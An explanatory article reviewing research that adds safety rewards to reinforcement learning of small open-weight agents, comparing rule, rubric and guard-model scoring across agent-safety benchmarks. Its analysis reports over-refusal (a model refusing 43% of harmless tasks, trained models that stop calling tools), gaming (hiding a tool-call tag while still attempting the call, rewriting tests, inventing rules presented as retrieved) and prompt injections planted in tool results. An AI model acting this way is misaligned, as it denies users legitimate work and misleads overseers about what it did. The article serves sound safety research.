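# Academic experiments that add safety rewards to the reinforcement learning of open-weight agents

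## Reinforcement learning of agents, and where a safety reward enters

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over several turns. It calls tools, such as a file system, an email account or a web browser, reads what they return and chooses its next step. Many developers improve these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and the developers update the parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually depends on whether the agent finished the task. Since 2025 several research groups have added a safety term, a part of the score that depends on whether the agent behaved safely during the attempt. They have mostly tried it on small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further.

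One reason to train agents for safety is that models respond less safely when they can use tools than when they only write text. *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested sixteen agents and rated an average of 68.4% of responses safe in cases that involved only text, but 30.4% in cases where the agent could act on a simulated environment. The text cases had the higher score even though they contained deliberate attempts to trick the model and most of the others did not. Warnings in the prompt helped little. A list of failures to avoid did nothing for weaker models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Claude-3.5-Sonnet's safety score stayed below 70% even with a longer version. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had the lowest score at 18.8%, is one of the models that the training experiments start from.

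### One task, turn by turn

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the log files older than ninety days from a project folder. The agent has one tool that lists the files in a folder with their dates, and another that deletes whatever matches a pattern. The pattern can be a single file name or an asterisk, which matches everything.

In its first turn, the agent writes some reasoning and calls the listing tool, which returns forty names. In its second, it calls the deleting tool on the twelve old logs, and in its third, it tells the user that the job is done. A turn is one output of the model together with the tool result or user reply that follows it. A trajectory is the full record of the attempt: reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. Benchmarks run the same loop. The agent either answers or calls a tool, in which case the environment executes the call and adds the result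 to the history, and the agent chooses again. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) uses a training method in which refusing is also a tool, and calling it ends the trajectory as an answer does.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey by Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), treats reinforcement learning of chat models as a decision problem with a single step: one prompt, one response, one reward. An agent, by contrast, takes many steps, observes only part of the state of its environment (it does not know what is in the files it has not opened), and changes that state as it acts. This matters for safety because an agent that deletes the wrong files in its second turn may be unable to recover them in its third, whereas a bad sentence in a draft can still be removed before anyone reads it.

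### From a score to a changed model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training shifts these probabilities. The algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues use, and a common choice for this kind of work, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The trainer samples several trajectories for the same task from the current model, scores each, and computes for each an advantage:

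advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes a trajectory's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it scored above its group's average, and less likely if its advantage is negative. The objective also caps how much an update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and it adds a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically as large as the model, to estimate the reward to expect from each attempt. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves considerable memory.

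In a group of four attempts at the file task, each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the old logs are gone at the end and 0 otherwise. If two attempts succeed and two fail, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Another common convention for the standard deviation divides by three instead of four, which would make the advantages ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate, along with group size and how varied the rewards are. Group sizes differ a lot. The DeepSeekMath experiments sampled 64 outputs per question, while Agarwal and colleagues sample four trajectories per task.

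If all four trajectories earn the same reward, this formula sets every advantage to zero and the model learns nothing from the group, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) describes. A completion reward therefore provides no training signal on a task that the model always completes, and a safety term may be the only part of the reward that differs between trajectories. But if all four trajectories make the same unsafe move and receive the same penalty, the penalty cancels out and does not discourage the move.

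According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the answers vary little, and one 2025 proposal drops the division for that reason, although this gives less weight to rare successes on hard questions. If three trajectories in a group are safe and score 1 and one is unsafe and scores 0, the unsafe one gets an advantage of −1.73 with the division and −0.75 without it. The division therefore gives more weight to a rare lapse, which someone training for safety might want.

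In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage. If an agent sensibly lists the files in a folder and then deletes the whole folder, a penalty for the deletion also makes the listing less likely. Agarwal and colleagues leave the tokens of tool results out of the update because the agent did not write them, but this does not identify which of the agent's own actions was bad. The survey by Zhang and colleagues treats assigning credit to single tool calls in long trajectories as a largely unsolved problem.

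Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly redistributes behaviour that the model already has. In the DeepSeekMath experiments, training raised the accuracy of the majority answer among many samples but not the chance that at least one sample was right. DeepSeekMath interprets this as a sign that training made existing correct answers more frequent without adding to the model's basic ability. This result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model doing mathematics, but if something similar holds for agents, a safety term can reinforce careful deletion only if it appears in some of the sampled trajectories.

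### What a reward for completion leaves out

The survey's general reward for agents has three cases: a reward for completing the task, optional smaller rewards for progress at single steps, and zero otherwise. It has no case for damage. This omission is deliberate, since the survey also places training to refuse harmful requests outside its scope. The table shows the effect in the made-up file task. It gives the reward and then the advantage for four trajectories, first with the completion reward alone, then with one or two points subtracted for deleting files that the user wanted to keep.

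| Trajectory | Completion only | One point off | Two points off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lists the files, deletes the twelve old logs | 1, +1.00 | 1, +1.73 | 1, +1.41 |
| B: deletes the whole folder with an asterisk | 1, +1.00 | 0, −0.58 | −1, −1.41 |
| C: finds a log marked "keep", asks the user, stops | 0, −1.00 | 0, −0.58 | 0, 0.00 |
| D: lists the files again and again until its turns run out | 0, −1.00 | 0, −0.58 | 0, 0.00 |

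If the reward counts only completion, A and B score the same, because both removed the old logs. C, which stopped to ask, scores as low as D, which ran in circles, so training on this group would make the agent less likely to ask. Subtracting one point for wrong deletions stops the reinforcement of B, but wiping the folder then scores the same as asking a question. Subtracting two points ranks B below C. Neither penalty raises C above D. To do that, the designer has to reward well-placed questions, and if that reward is too large, the agent will presumably ask about everything. There are several competing ways to weigh completion against safety.

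A score on the end state can also miss the timing of an unsafe act. Agarwal and colleagues describe an agent that follows a malicious instruction, opens a sensitive page and only then stops. Its end state may be much the same as that of an agent that refused at once.

The researchers have aimed safety terms at quite different kinds of behaviour:

- Refusing harmful requests. One test task in Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, has the agent find a passport forger on the dark web and email an order. Its harmless twin has the agent find a consular office and report a lost passport.
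- Asking, or checking, before a risky action. Zhang, Cui and colleagues give the example of an agent told to email "John" when the address book holds several Johns, and of one that switches off all the fire alarms because somebody told it to.
- Ignoring injected instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a prompt or a tool result to divert the agent from the user's task. The user asks for an analysis of recent sales promotions, say, and a tool result contains an order to fetch confidential supplier records.
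- Withholding private data that the agent comes across while it does something legitimate, such as answering an email.
- Not cheating the test. A coding agent whose reward depends on passing a set of tests can rewrite the tests.

These cases do not all call for the same response. An agent should refuse the passport order, but it can ignore an injected instruction and finish the user's job. An agent that learned only to stop would handle the passport order well but be fairly useless when it met an injected instruction.

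### What the benchmarks count

Four measures recur in these experiments. The harmful-action rate is the share of test cases in which the agent takes an action that the test counts as harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Task success is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, and over-refusal is when the agent refuses or stops work on a legitimate task. The first two mean little without the last two, because an agent that refuses everything scores zero on both. Agarwal and colleagues found over-refusal in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model from Microsoft that they describe as safety-oriented. Before they trained it further, it refused 43% of the harmless tasks in AgentHarm.

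The experiments draw on a fairly small set of public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Test | Main measures | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Openly malicious requests: 110 base tasks, expanded to 440, with harmless twins | Harm score; refusal rate | Harm lower; refusals higher on harmful tasks, lower on harmless ones |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments, eight kinds of risk | Share of trajectories judged safe | Higher |
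| Agent Security Bench | Prompt injection and related attacks in ten scenarios | Attack success rate; completion of unattacked tasks | Lower; higher |
| InjecAgent | Instructions planted in tool results | Attack success rate | Lower |
| AgentDojo | Harmless user tasks with instructions planted in tool results | Attack success rate; task success | Lower; higher |
| PrivacyLens | Handling of private information during a task, from 493 starting situations | Leakage rate; helpfulness | Lower; higher |
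| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, version 3 | Ordinary tool use over several turns | Share of tasks that leave the simulated system in the correct final state | Higher |

The harm score in AgentHarm measures how competently the agent carries out the malicious task. For the forged passport, the grading code checks whether the agent called all the required tools, called them in the right order and sent the email to the right address. A language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. An agent that passes some of the checks gets partial credit. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose to grade competence so that an attack that leaves the agent willing but incoherent would not count as a full success. A low harm score can therefore mean that the agent refused or that it did the task badly. For this reason, Andriushchenko and colleagues track refusals separately, and Agarwal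 and colleagues report a further harm score for the trajectories in which the agent did not refuse.

Agent-SafetyBench uses a 7-billion-parameter judge model fine-tuned on 4,000 hand-labelled trajectories. The judge agreed with human labels on 91.5% of 200 trajectories from a model outside the training data, compared with 75.5% for GPT-4o without such training. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) says the released benchmark has no measure of task completion, and adds its own judge of helpfulness for the 735 cases that an agent can fulfil safely. It also reports the share of unsafe responses as the "attack success rate", although many of the cases involve no attacker. A higher number on Agent-SafetyBench can therefore be better or worse, depending on the metric reported.

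*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition of a successful injection, under which the agent must use all the tools that the attacker wanted it to use. The highest average attack success rate it reports, over thirteen models, is 84.30%. Agarwal and colleagues end a run as soon as the agent follows the injected instruction, and they count either explicitly refusing or completing the user's task without comment as safe behaviour. For PrivacyLens, they add an adjusted leakage rate. They define it in one place as leakage among helpful trajectories and in another as leakage among trajectories without a refusal, and these definitions can give different rates.

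Studies in this literature also use Agent-SafetyBench for both training and testing. Agarwal and colleagues train on its tasks and keep the other benchmarks for testing, so a gain on Agent-SafetyBench would mean something different in their study than in one that trained on other tasks.

### Earlier moral rewards, and who runs the experiments now

Researchers were scoring an agent's conduct separately from its success before language models could use tools. *Jiminy Cricket* (2021) and *MACHIAVELLI* (2023) used text games in which a player earns points for progress and the researchers separately assess whether the moves were moral. BELLS, a later framework for testing safeguards, builds on the MACHIAVELLI environment. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) applied moral rewards to language-model agents in matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player picks from a few actions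 and a table gives the payoffs. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) computed the best moves in such games for a selfish player and for a moral one, who asks what would happen if everybody acted alike. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of moves. In a simulated market with two sellers and a prompt that stressed competition, the selfish version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged well below it. This study trained a closed model to imitate worked examples and used no reinforcement learning. The experiments that add safety terms also score success and conduct separately, but their agents work with files, inboxes and web pages instead of games.

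Several of these experiments come from companies. Agarwal and colleagues work at Microsoft Research, and other studies come from Ant Group and from Huawei with Tsinghua University. The experiments form a class because they all use small open-weight models and their methods are published. The Microsoft study is typical. It uses three models of 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, a public set of tasks, an open-source training library and machines with four A100 graphics processors each. Its appendix includes the instructions given to the judge that scores the trajectories, so another group could repeat or change the scoring.

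## Scoring behaviour with rules, rubrics and guard models

To reinforce safe behaviour, a trainer has to give each trajectory a numerical score. A program can check the trajectory against fixed rules or against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one task. The trainer can also use a guard model, a separate model trained to judge whether a text or trajectory is safe. The scoring method affects what the agent learns, because the agent learns whatever raises the score, and some ways of raising it have little to do with safety.

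### Fixed rules for executing, refusing and asking

In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group scored their agents with fixed rules. They labelled each user request benign, malicious or sensitive. A sensitive request is innocent in itself but calls for an action that could do damage. The agent should carry out benign requests at once, refuse malicious ones, and ask for confirmation of sensitive ones. Tools got the same labels. A malicious tool returns text meant to steer the agent into a harmful call, and a sensitive tool has powers, for example over money or private data, that an attacker could exploit with such text.

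The reward is a product of yes/no checks, each worth 1 or 0:

reward = output ends properly × reasoning tags are closed × behaviour is correct

What counts as correct behaviour depends on the label:

- For a benign request, the agent must make at least one well-formed tool call and must not ask for confirmation.
- For a malicious request, it must make no tool call, and a classifier must recognise its final answer as a refusal.
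- For a sensitive request, it must ask for confirmation, then act if the user says yes and hold back if the user says no.
- When a tool returns malicious instructions, the agent must tell the user what the tool attempted, and then follow the same yes-or-no rule.

When the scores from several checks are multiplied together, one failed check reduces the whole reward to zero. Sha and colleagues at first penalised only the tag that marks a tool call, which a program can detect, when the request was malicious. The model learned to leave out the tag but kept trying to call the tool. They added the refusal classifier later.

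The labels address a problem in the file-deletion task above, where penalties alone could not reward the agent for asking. If a request is labelled "sensitive", only an agent that asks can earn the reward. Sha and colleagues give a very similar example, in which an administrator wants the temporary files in an old cache folder removed and the trained agent requests approval first. But the label fixes the right response before the agent has looked at anything. An agent that lists the files, sees that they are all expired logs and deletes them would get zero reward.

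The training environment has no real user, so when the agent asks for confirmation, a program answers "yes" or "no" at random. If both answers are equally likely, an agent that asks and then ignores the answer earns the reward half the time, while one that follows the answer always earns it. This gives the agent a reason to follow the answer but no reason to ask a clear question, because the answer doesn't depend on what the agent asked or whether the action was sensible.

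The training data is synthetic. DeepSeek-671B generated 20,000 user prompts and 5,000 tool outputs from templates. A filter then removed near-duplicates, known prompt-injection patterns and prompts with forbidden keywords. Removing injection patterns is rather odd for a study of this kind. The researchers spot-checked the remainder by hand.

The check for benign requests is the weakest part of the design. It tests whether the agent made a well-formed call, not whether the call was right or the task got done.

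### Near-perfect scores on home-made tests

Sha and colleagues trained two versions each of a 7-billion-parameter and a 14-billion-parameter model, one on threats from users alone and the other on threats from both users and tools. They compared these with the untrained models, both on their own and behind a safeguard that they call "prompt guarded" but do not describe. Their measures of usefulness include the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and its "Live" part, which uses queries and functions contributed by users.

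| Model | Training | Own malicious-request test (higher is better) | InjecAgent (lower is better) | BFCL (higher is better) | BFCL-Live (higher is better) | Own utility test (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 0.9 | 36.8 | 95.3 | 75.2 | 56.0 |
| 7B | None, prompt guarded | 35.0 | 4.0 | 91.0 | 58.9 | 46.3 |
| 7B | User threats | 99.2 | 26.7 | 84.3 | 54.7 | 97.0 |
| 7B | User and tool threats | 99.9 | 28.3 | 91.3 | 54.7 | 92.5 |
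| 14B | None | 5.6 | 12.4 | 95.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| 14B | None, prompt guarded | 64.9 | 0.1 | 59.3 | 32.9 | 4.3 |
| 14B | User threats | 97.3 | 51.4 | 68.5 | 32.2 | 92.5 |
| 14B | User and tool threats | 99.2 | 3.0 | 67.3 | 42.2 | 94.6 |

The paper claims that this training makes agents much safer while preserving their usefulness. Safety improves sharply on the group's own tests, with the 7B model rising from 0.9 to 99.9 on malicious requests, but these tests come from the same kind of synthetic data as the training set. On the study's only public benchmark of user-side threats, the fully trained models improve from 15.3 to 50.1 (7B) and from 31.9 to 43.5 (14B), while the prompt-guarded 14B model reaches 91.5 without any training.

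The public benchmarks contradict the claim about usefulness. On BFCL-Live, the fully trained 7B model falls from 75.2 to 54.7 and the 14B model from 74.8 to 42.2. Sha and colleagues argue that the losses are small by quoting the fall from 95.3 to 91.3 on ordinary BFCL, the smallest loss of any trained model in the table. Scores on their own utility test rise, and the reward may well explain why the two kinds of test give different results. Training rewarded the agent for making any tool call whenever a request was harmless, which would raise its score on a test of willingness to act. BFCL checks that the function and its arguments are correct, and it includes cases in which none of the available functions fits.

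Training on user threats alone had a worse side effect. An agent that learns to refuse malicious users can become easier to hijack through its tools, as the 14B model did when its attack success rate on InjecAgent rose from 12.4 to 51.4. The training may have caused this by teaching the model to act promptly on harmless requests, since the user's own request in an injection attack is harmless. But that does not explain why the same training lowered the 7B model's rate, or why the 14B model's rate fell from 43.6 to 34.2 on the "enhanced" version of InjecAgent, which words the planted instructions more forcefully. Adding tool-side threats to the training brought the 14B model's rate down to 3.0.

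This experiment would be hard to repeat. The paper omits the names of the 7B and 14B models, the learning rate, batch size, number of training steps and hardware. Its prose and tables also disagree in places. For instance, the prose gives the unprotected models' InjecAgent score as 15.3, but the table gives 36.8 and 12.4. It is also unclear which public benchmark Sha and colleagues used for user-side threats. They call it "Agent SafetyBench" but cite the paper on Agent Security Bench. Their description, in which many prompts are sensitive but not malicious, fits Agent-SafetyBench better. They also count a request for confirmation as a success, so their scores on this benchmark are not comparable with anyone else's.

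### A checklist for every task

A reward of 1 or 0 cannot distinguish an agent that carries out a malicious request in full from one that makes a single bad call and then refuses. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to give a finer score. The team is from Tsinghua University and Huawei, and four of its members also worked on Agent-SafetyBench.

For every training task, GPT-5.1 writes the user's request, the simulated environment and a rubric. The rubric has up to four dimensions: tool-use safety, argument safety, response safety and helpfulness. Each dimension contains yes/no criteria built from templates, such as "must call this tool", "must call this tool before that one", or "the amount must stay below 1,000". A program checks all the criteria except whether the final answer is a refusal. Refusals are hard to detect by keywords, so a guard model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, identifies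 them. The instructions to GPT-5.1 also warn against crude text patterns. For example, a rubric that forbids the word "drugs" would penalise an agent for writing that it cannot help with drugs.

The score for a dimension runs from −1 to +1, and the reward is a weighted average over the dimensions:

dimension score = 2 × (weighted share of its criteria that the trajectory meets) − 1

reward = sum of (dimension weight × dimension score) / sum of dimension weights

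The dimension weights depend on the type of task. In the order given above, they are 3.0, 0.5, 2.5 and 0 for harmful tasks; 2.5, 2.0, 1.5 and 2.5 for sensitive ones; and 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 3.0 for benign ones.

On a harmful task, an agent that refuses without calling a tool gets +1 on each dimension that counts, so its reward is 1. An agent that calls a forbidden tool and then refuses might get −1 for tool use and +1 for the other two dimensions, which gives (−3.0 + 0.5 + 2.5) / 6.0 = 0. If it also reports the harmful result to the user, the reward is (−3.0 + 0.5 − 2.5) / 6.0 = −0.83. The rules of Sha and colleagues would give these three cases rewards of 1, 0 and 0.

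Suppose that GPT-5.1 wrote a rubric for the file-deletion task, one of the sensitive tasks. For tool use, the agent must list the files before it deletes any. For arguments, the deletion pattern must not be a bare asterisk (importance 3), and the path must stay inside the project folder (importance 1). For response, the final message must contain no private data. For helpfulness, the agent must call the deletion tool at least once. An agent that lists the files and then wipes the folder with an asterisk meets a quarter of the argument criteria by weight, so that dimension scores 2 × 0.25 − 1 = −0.5. The other three dimensions each score 1, so the agent's reward is (2.5 × 1 + 2.0 × (−0.5) + 1.5 × 1 + 2.5 × 1) / 8.5 = 0.65.

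| Trajectory | Tool use | Arguments | Response | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the files, deletes the twelve old logs | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.00 |
| Lists the files, deletes everything | +1 | −0.5 | +1 | +1 | 0.65 |
| Lists the files, asks the user, stops | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.41 |

With this made-up rubric, wiping the folder scores higher than asking. To handle such cases, Loye and colleagues let a rubric mark a criterion as strict, so that breaking it gives the whole dimension a penalty score. If that score is −1, the reward for wiping the folder drops only to 0.53, because the other three dimensions still count in its favour. The rubric would have to penalise the deletion under tool use as well. A rubric gives a finer score, but its writer (here GPT-5.1) has to anticipate the bad action and penalise it under dimensions that carry enough weight.

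The reward has two more terms. A trajectory that runs out of tokens before it finishes gets a flat −0.5. One whose final answer has an empty reasoning section loses 0.6, because the model could otherwise learn to skip its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria.

The training set has 2,353 tasks, of which 2,000 are harmful, 235 sensitive and only 118 benign. Loye and colleagues train with GRPO for three passes through the data. In each pass they sample eight trajectories per task, each with at most four turns, for a total of about 56,000 trajectories. Training Qwen3-8B takes about three and a half hours on eight A800 GPUs.

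### Rubrics, rules and a guard model compared

This study is most useful because it also trained the same models on the same tasks with other rewards. The rule-based reward adapts the design of Sha and colleagues but drops the request for confirmation. The guard-model reward is +1 if Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B classifies the final response as safe, −1 if it does not, and −0.5 for unfinished trajectories. "Average risk" in the table is the mean of four measures: the share of unsafe trajectories on Agent-SafetyBench, the attack success rates on InjecAgent and on the direct-injection part of Agent Security Bench, and the AgentHarm harm score. The BFCL column averages its Live and non-Live parts.

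| Model | Reward | Average risk (lower is better) | Agent-SafetyBench, unsafe (lower is better) | Agent Security Bench, attacks (lower is better) | BFCL (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 52.7 | 61.1 | 91.3 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rules | 24.2 | 29.4 | 65.0 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Guard model | 26.0 | 31.8 | 67.0 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rubrics | 15.9 | 16.3 | 47.3 | 79.5 |
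| Qwen3-14B | Untrained | 54.8 | 59.3 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Rules | 26.4 | 26.1 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Guard model | 27.7 | 27.1 | 81.0 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Rubrics | 24.8 | 21.0 | 78.0 | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Untrained | 37.1 | 54.7 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Rules | 24.6 | 32.3 | 64.8 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Guard model | 20.7 | 29.9 | 50.5 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Rubrics | 28.2 | 40.4 | 69.8 | 71.0 |

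Any of the three rewards achieves most of the reduction in risk on the two Qwen models. Rubrics reduce risk much further than rules on Qwen3-8B (15.9 against 24.2) but only slightly further on Qwen3-14B (24.8 against 26.4). The small lead on the larger model comes almost entirely from Agent-SafetyBench. That benchmark also supplied 565 of the 805 tool names in the training environments, although Loye and colleagues wrote new code for the tools and used none of its test prompts. Rubrics and rules are level on direct injection. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so the 1.6-point gap on Qwen3-14B could be noise.

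The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the guard model. According to the appendix, it receives only the user's instruction and the agent's final response, whereas the rubrics cover every tool call. An agent could wipe a folder, report that the job was done, and still be rated safe by the guard model. A guard model that received the whole trajectory might do better or worse than rubrics, but these results don't show which.

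The study shows little about over-refusal. About 85% of the training tasks are harmful, and for most of those the right answer is to refuse. Qwen3-8B's AgentHarm harm score falls from 52.9 to 0.0 whether it is trained with rubrics or with rules, but a model that refused every request would also score 0.0. AgentHarm includes harmless versions of its tasks that could test for over-refusal, but Loye and colleagues report no results on them. BFCL scores drop by only about three to five points, which shows that the trained Qwen models still call functions when the request is plainly innocent.

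Loye and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time from the rubrics for Qwen3-8B. They express safety here as 100 minus average risk, so the full rubric scores 84.1.

| Rubric | Safety | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| All four dimensions | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Without response safety | 72.1 | Nearly unchanged |
| Without tool-use safety | 78.4 | Nearly unchanged |
| Without argument safety | 90.3 | 75.7 |
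| Without helpfulness | Slightly higher | 77.4 |

Removing response safety lowers the score the most, to 72.1, which is below the 75.8 achieved with the plain rules. This dimension contains the refusal check, the only criterion that depends on a guard model, so the programmatic checks alone do not account for the gains. Removing argument safety makes the agent safer on these benchmarks but worse at calling functions. Loye and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off that the dimension balances. It could equally be that the argument checks teach the agent to make correct calls, and that an agent that makes fewer correct calls also does less harm. The weights matter much less. When GPT-5.1 chose them for each task, safety was 0.1 to 3.0 points lower than with fixed weights.

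To test how far model-written rubrics can be trusted, Loye and colleagues corrected GPT-5.1's rubrics for 200 tasks by hand and scored the same trajectories with both versions. The scores differed by 0.11 on average, on a scale that runs roughly from −1 to 1. The difference was smallest for harmful tasks (0.07) and largest for sensitive ones (0.19), where the judgement is hardest. The corrected rubrics were generally stricter. When GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics five times, the scores from its own versions differed from each other by 0.12. Rubrics by Gemini-3-Pro and a large Qwen model were further from the corrected version, but this comparison favours GPT-5.1 because the corrected version was edited from GPT-5.1's rubrics.

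In one printed example, the user asks a phone assistant to clear unnecessary files and apps. The agents trained with rules and with the guard model look up the installed apps and delete two of them, including a banking app. The agent trained with rubrics asks which apps to delete. Loye and colleagues say that it "detects the risk", but its printed reasoning does not mention risk. It asks because it assumes, without trying the search tool, that it cannot find out how large the apps are. The search tool does return their sizes, as the other agents found. The behaviour is safer, but the example is poor evidence that the agent has learned to recognise danger.

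### Training runs that end in broken models

GLM-4.7-Flash has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. It scored 0.0 on BFCL after training with either the rule-based reward or the guard-model reward. The model repeated text or issued no tool calls, and Loye and colleagues call such a model degenerate. They repeated each failed run with two more random seeds, and every repeat failed too, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

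The two models with the lowest average risk in the whole comparison, a version of GLM-4.7-Flash (6.9) and a version of Qwen3-14B (11.8), cannot call functions. They look safe because they cannot use their tools and so have no way to misuse them. Anyone who looked only at the harm figures would pick these two as the best models.

Both failures came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of a better and a worse response without sampling new ones. Loye and colleagues attribute the failures to this lack of fresh samples. Another possible cause is that they drew all the pairs from Qwen3-8B. That model kept a BFCL score of 60.7 after DPO, while the two failures were in models that had not produced the pairs. They also used one learning rate for every method, and a rate that suits one method can be too high for another.

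Loye and colleagues blame the failures under the rule and guard rewards on the coarseness of the signal. This is plausible. The rule rewards refusing without a tool call on 85% of the tasks, so a model can score well by never calling a tool. The guard-model reward deducts 0.5 for text that never ends and 1 for an unsafe answer, so endless text scores better than an unsafe answer. But the same rewards did not break the Qwen models, and only the rubric version also penalises empty reasoning. Loye and colleagues did not test that penalty separately, so it is not clear whether the rubrics or the penalty kept GLM-4.7-Flash working. With the rubric reward, GLM-4.7-Flash still gained less than the Qwen models did. Its average risk fell from 37.1 to 28.2, and its attack success rate on Agent Security Bench did not improve.

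Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models to reproduce safe trajectories by Gemini 2.5 Flash, avoided outright collapse but raised the attack success rate on InjecAgent for all three models. The rate rose from 5.5 to 21.9 on Qwen3-8B and from 0.4 to 36.0 on GLM-4.7-Flash.

Other groups use the reward itself to discourage malformed or fake tool use. Agarwal and colleagues, whose judge compares pairs of trajectories instead of scoring each alone, add up to two points for output that a program can parse. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), the model is supposed to look up safety rules with a tool before it answers, but it sometimes invented rules and presented them as retrieved. The reward takes its safety score from Qwen3Guard and adds a point for complying with sensitive prompts, to counter over-refusal. It deducts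 0.4 points for each faulty tool call and gives nothing for an answer with invented rules.

### A guard model that reads the whole trajectory

A guard model made for chat may be a poor judge of agents. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several guard models on ATBench, a set of 1,000 agent trajectories from their own institution, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Qwen3Guard recognised 0.4% of the unsafe trajectories, or about two of 497. The laboratory's own guard model, AgentDoG 1.5, reads the complete trajectory and the tool descriptions. Before classifying the trajectory as safe or unsafe, it writes a short analysis of what the agent based its decisions on, whether the intent was legitimate and what the consequences were. The 4-billion-parameter version recognised 80.3% of the unsafe trajectories, and 69.2% of those it flagged were unsafe. Its performance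 was close to GPT-5.4's on the same test, but if used as a source of reward, it would still miss about a fifth of the unsafe behaviour and penalise a fair amount of safe behaviour.

Liu and colleagues used AgentDoG 1.5 to train Qwen3.5-4B as an agent, in three ways. For supervised training, the guard model filtered a set of synthetic safe trajectories down to 28,705, to which they added 50,000 ordinary tool-use examples. For reinforcement learning, they built 15,222 tasks in small simulated environments. A program scores whether the agent completed the task (U), the guard model scores whether it behaved safely (S), and the reward depends on the task:

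- ordinary task: U
- malicious request: S
- injected instructions: 0.25 × U × S + 0.25 × S + 0.5 × U

If U and S are each 0 or 1, an agent that does the user's job but also obeys the injected instruction gets 0.5, while one that resists the injection but fails at the job gets 0.25. The third version of the agent had supervised training, then reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Both |
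|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harm score (lower is better) | 57.5 | 20.3 | 28.5 | 18.0 |
| AgentHarm, score on harmless twins (higher is better) | 83.6 | 83.3 | 64.9 | 84.2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench, judged safe (higher is better) | 34.4 | 53.2 | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Agent Security Bench, attack success (lower is better) | 90.4 | 23.8 | 65.0 | 46.8 |
| AgentDojo, attack success (lower is better) | 10.5 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
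| AgentDojo, task success without attack (higher is better) | 77.2 | 42.5 | 80.5 | 53.0 |
| AgentDyn, task success without attack (higher is better) | 49.4 | 6.1 | 19.4 | 22.8 |
| BFCL (higher is better) | 76.0 | 81.1 | 67.8 | 81.3 |

AgentDyn resembles AgentDojo but has longer tasks, such as shopping and managing code repositories, in which the agent's actions change the environment.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the combination improves safety while "guaranteeing general task utility". It gives the best results on AgentHarm and Agent-SafetyBench and, unlike reinforcement learning alone, keeps the score on harmless twins intact. But task success falls from 77.2 to 53.0 on AgentDojo and by more than half on AgentDyn. Most of the evidence for preserved utility is the BFCL score, which comes only from the non-Live categories. These test function calling within a single turn, sometimes with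 several calls at once. The supervised model scores higher on them than the untrained model but completes barely half as many AgentDojo tasks.

On AgentDojo, a control model trained only on the 50,000 ordinary tool-use examples fell even further, to 36.1, so the safety data is not the main cause of the drop there. On AgentDyn, the control model fell to 25.0, and adding the safety data lowered the score to 6.1. Some of the loss that seems to come from safety training therefore comes from fine-tuning a capable small model on other models' examples.

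Reinforcement learning after the supervised stage restored some of the agent's lost ability but made it less resistant to attacks. The attack success rate roughly doubled on Agent Security Bench, from 23.8 to 46.8, and also rose on AgentDojo. This is about what one would expect from a reward that still gives half credit for finishing a job while obeying the attacker, although an agent that can complete more tasks can also complete more of the attacker's. The reported results may also be slightly inflated. Liu and colleagues saved the model every 50 steps, for up to 400 steps, and reported the best checkpoint. If they used the benchmarks themselves to choose it, some of the gain comes from the selection.

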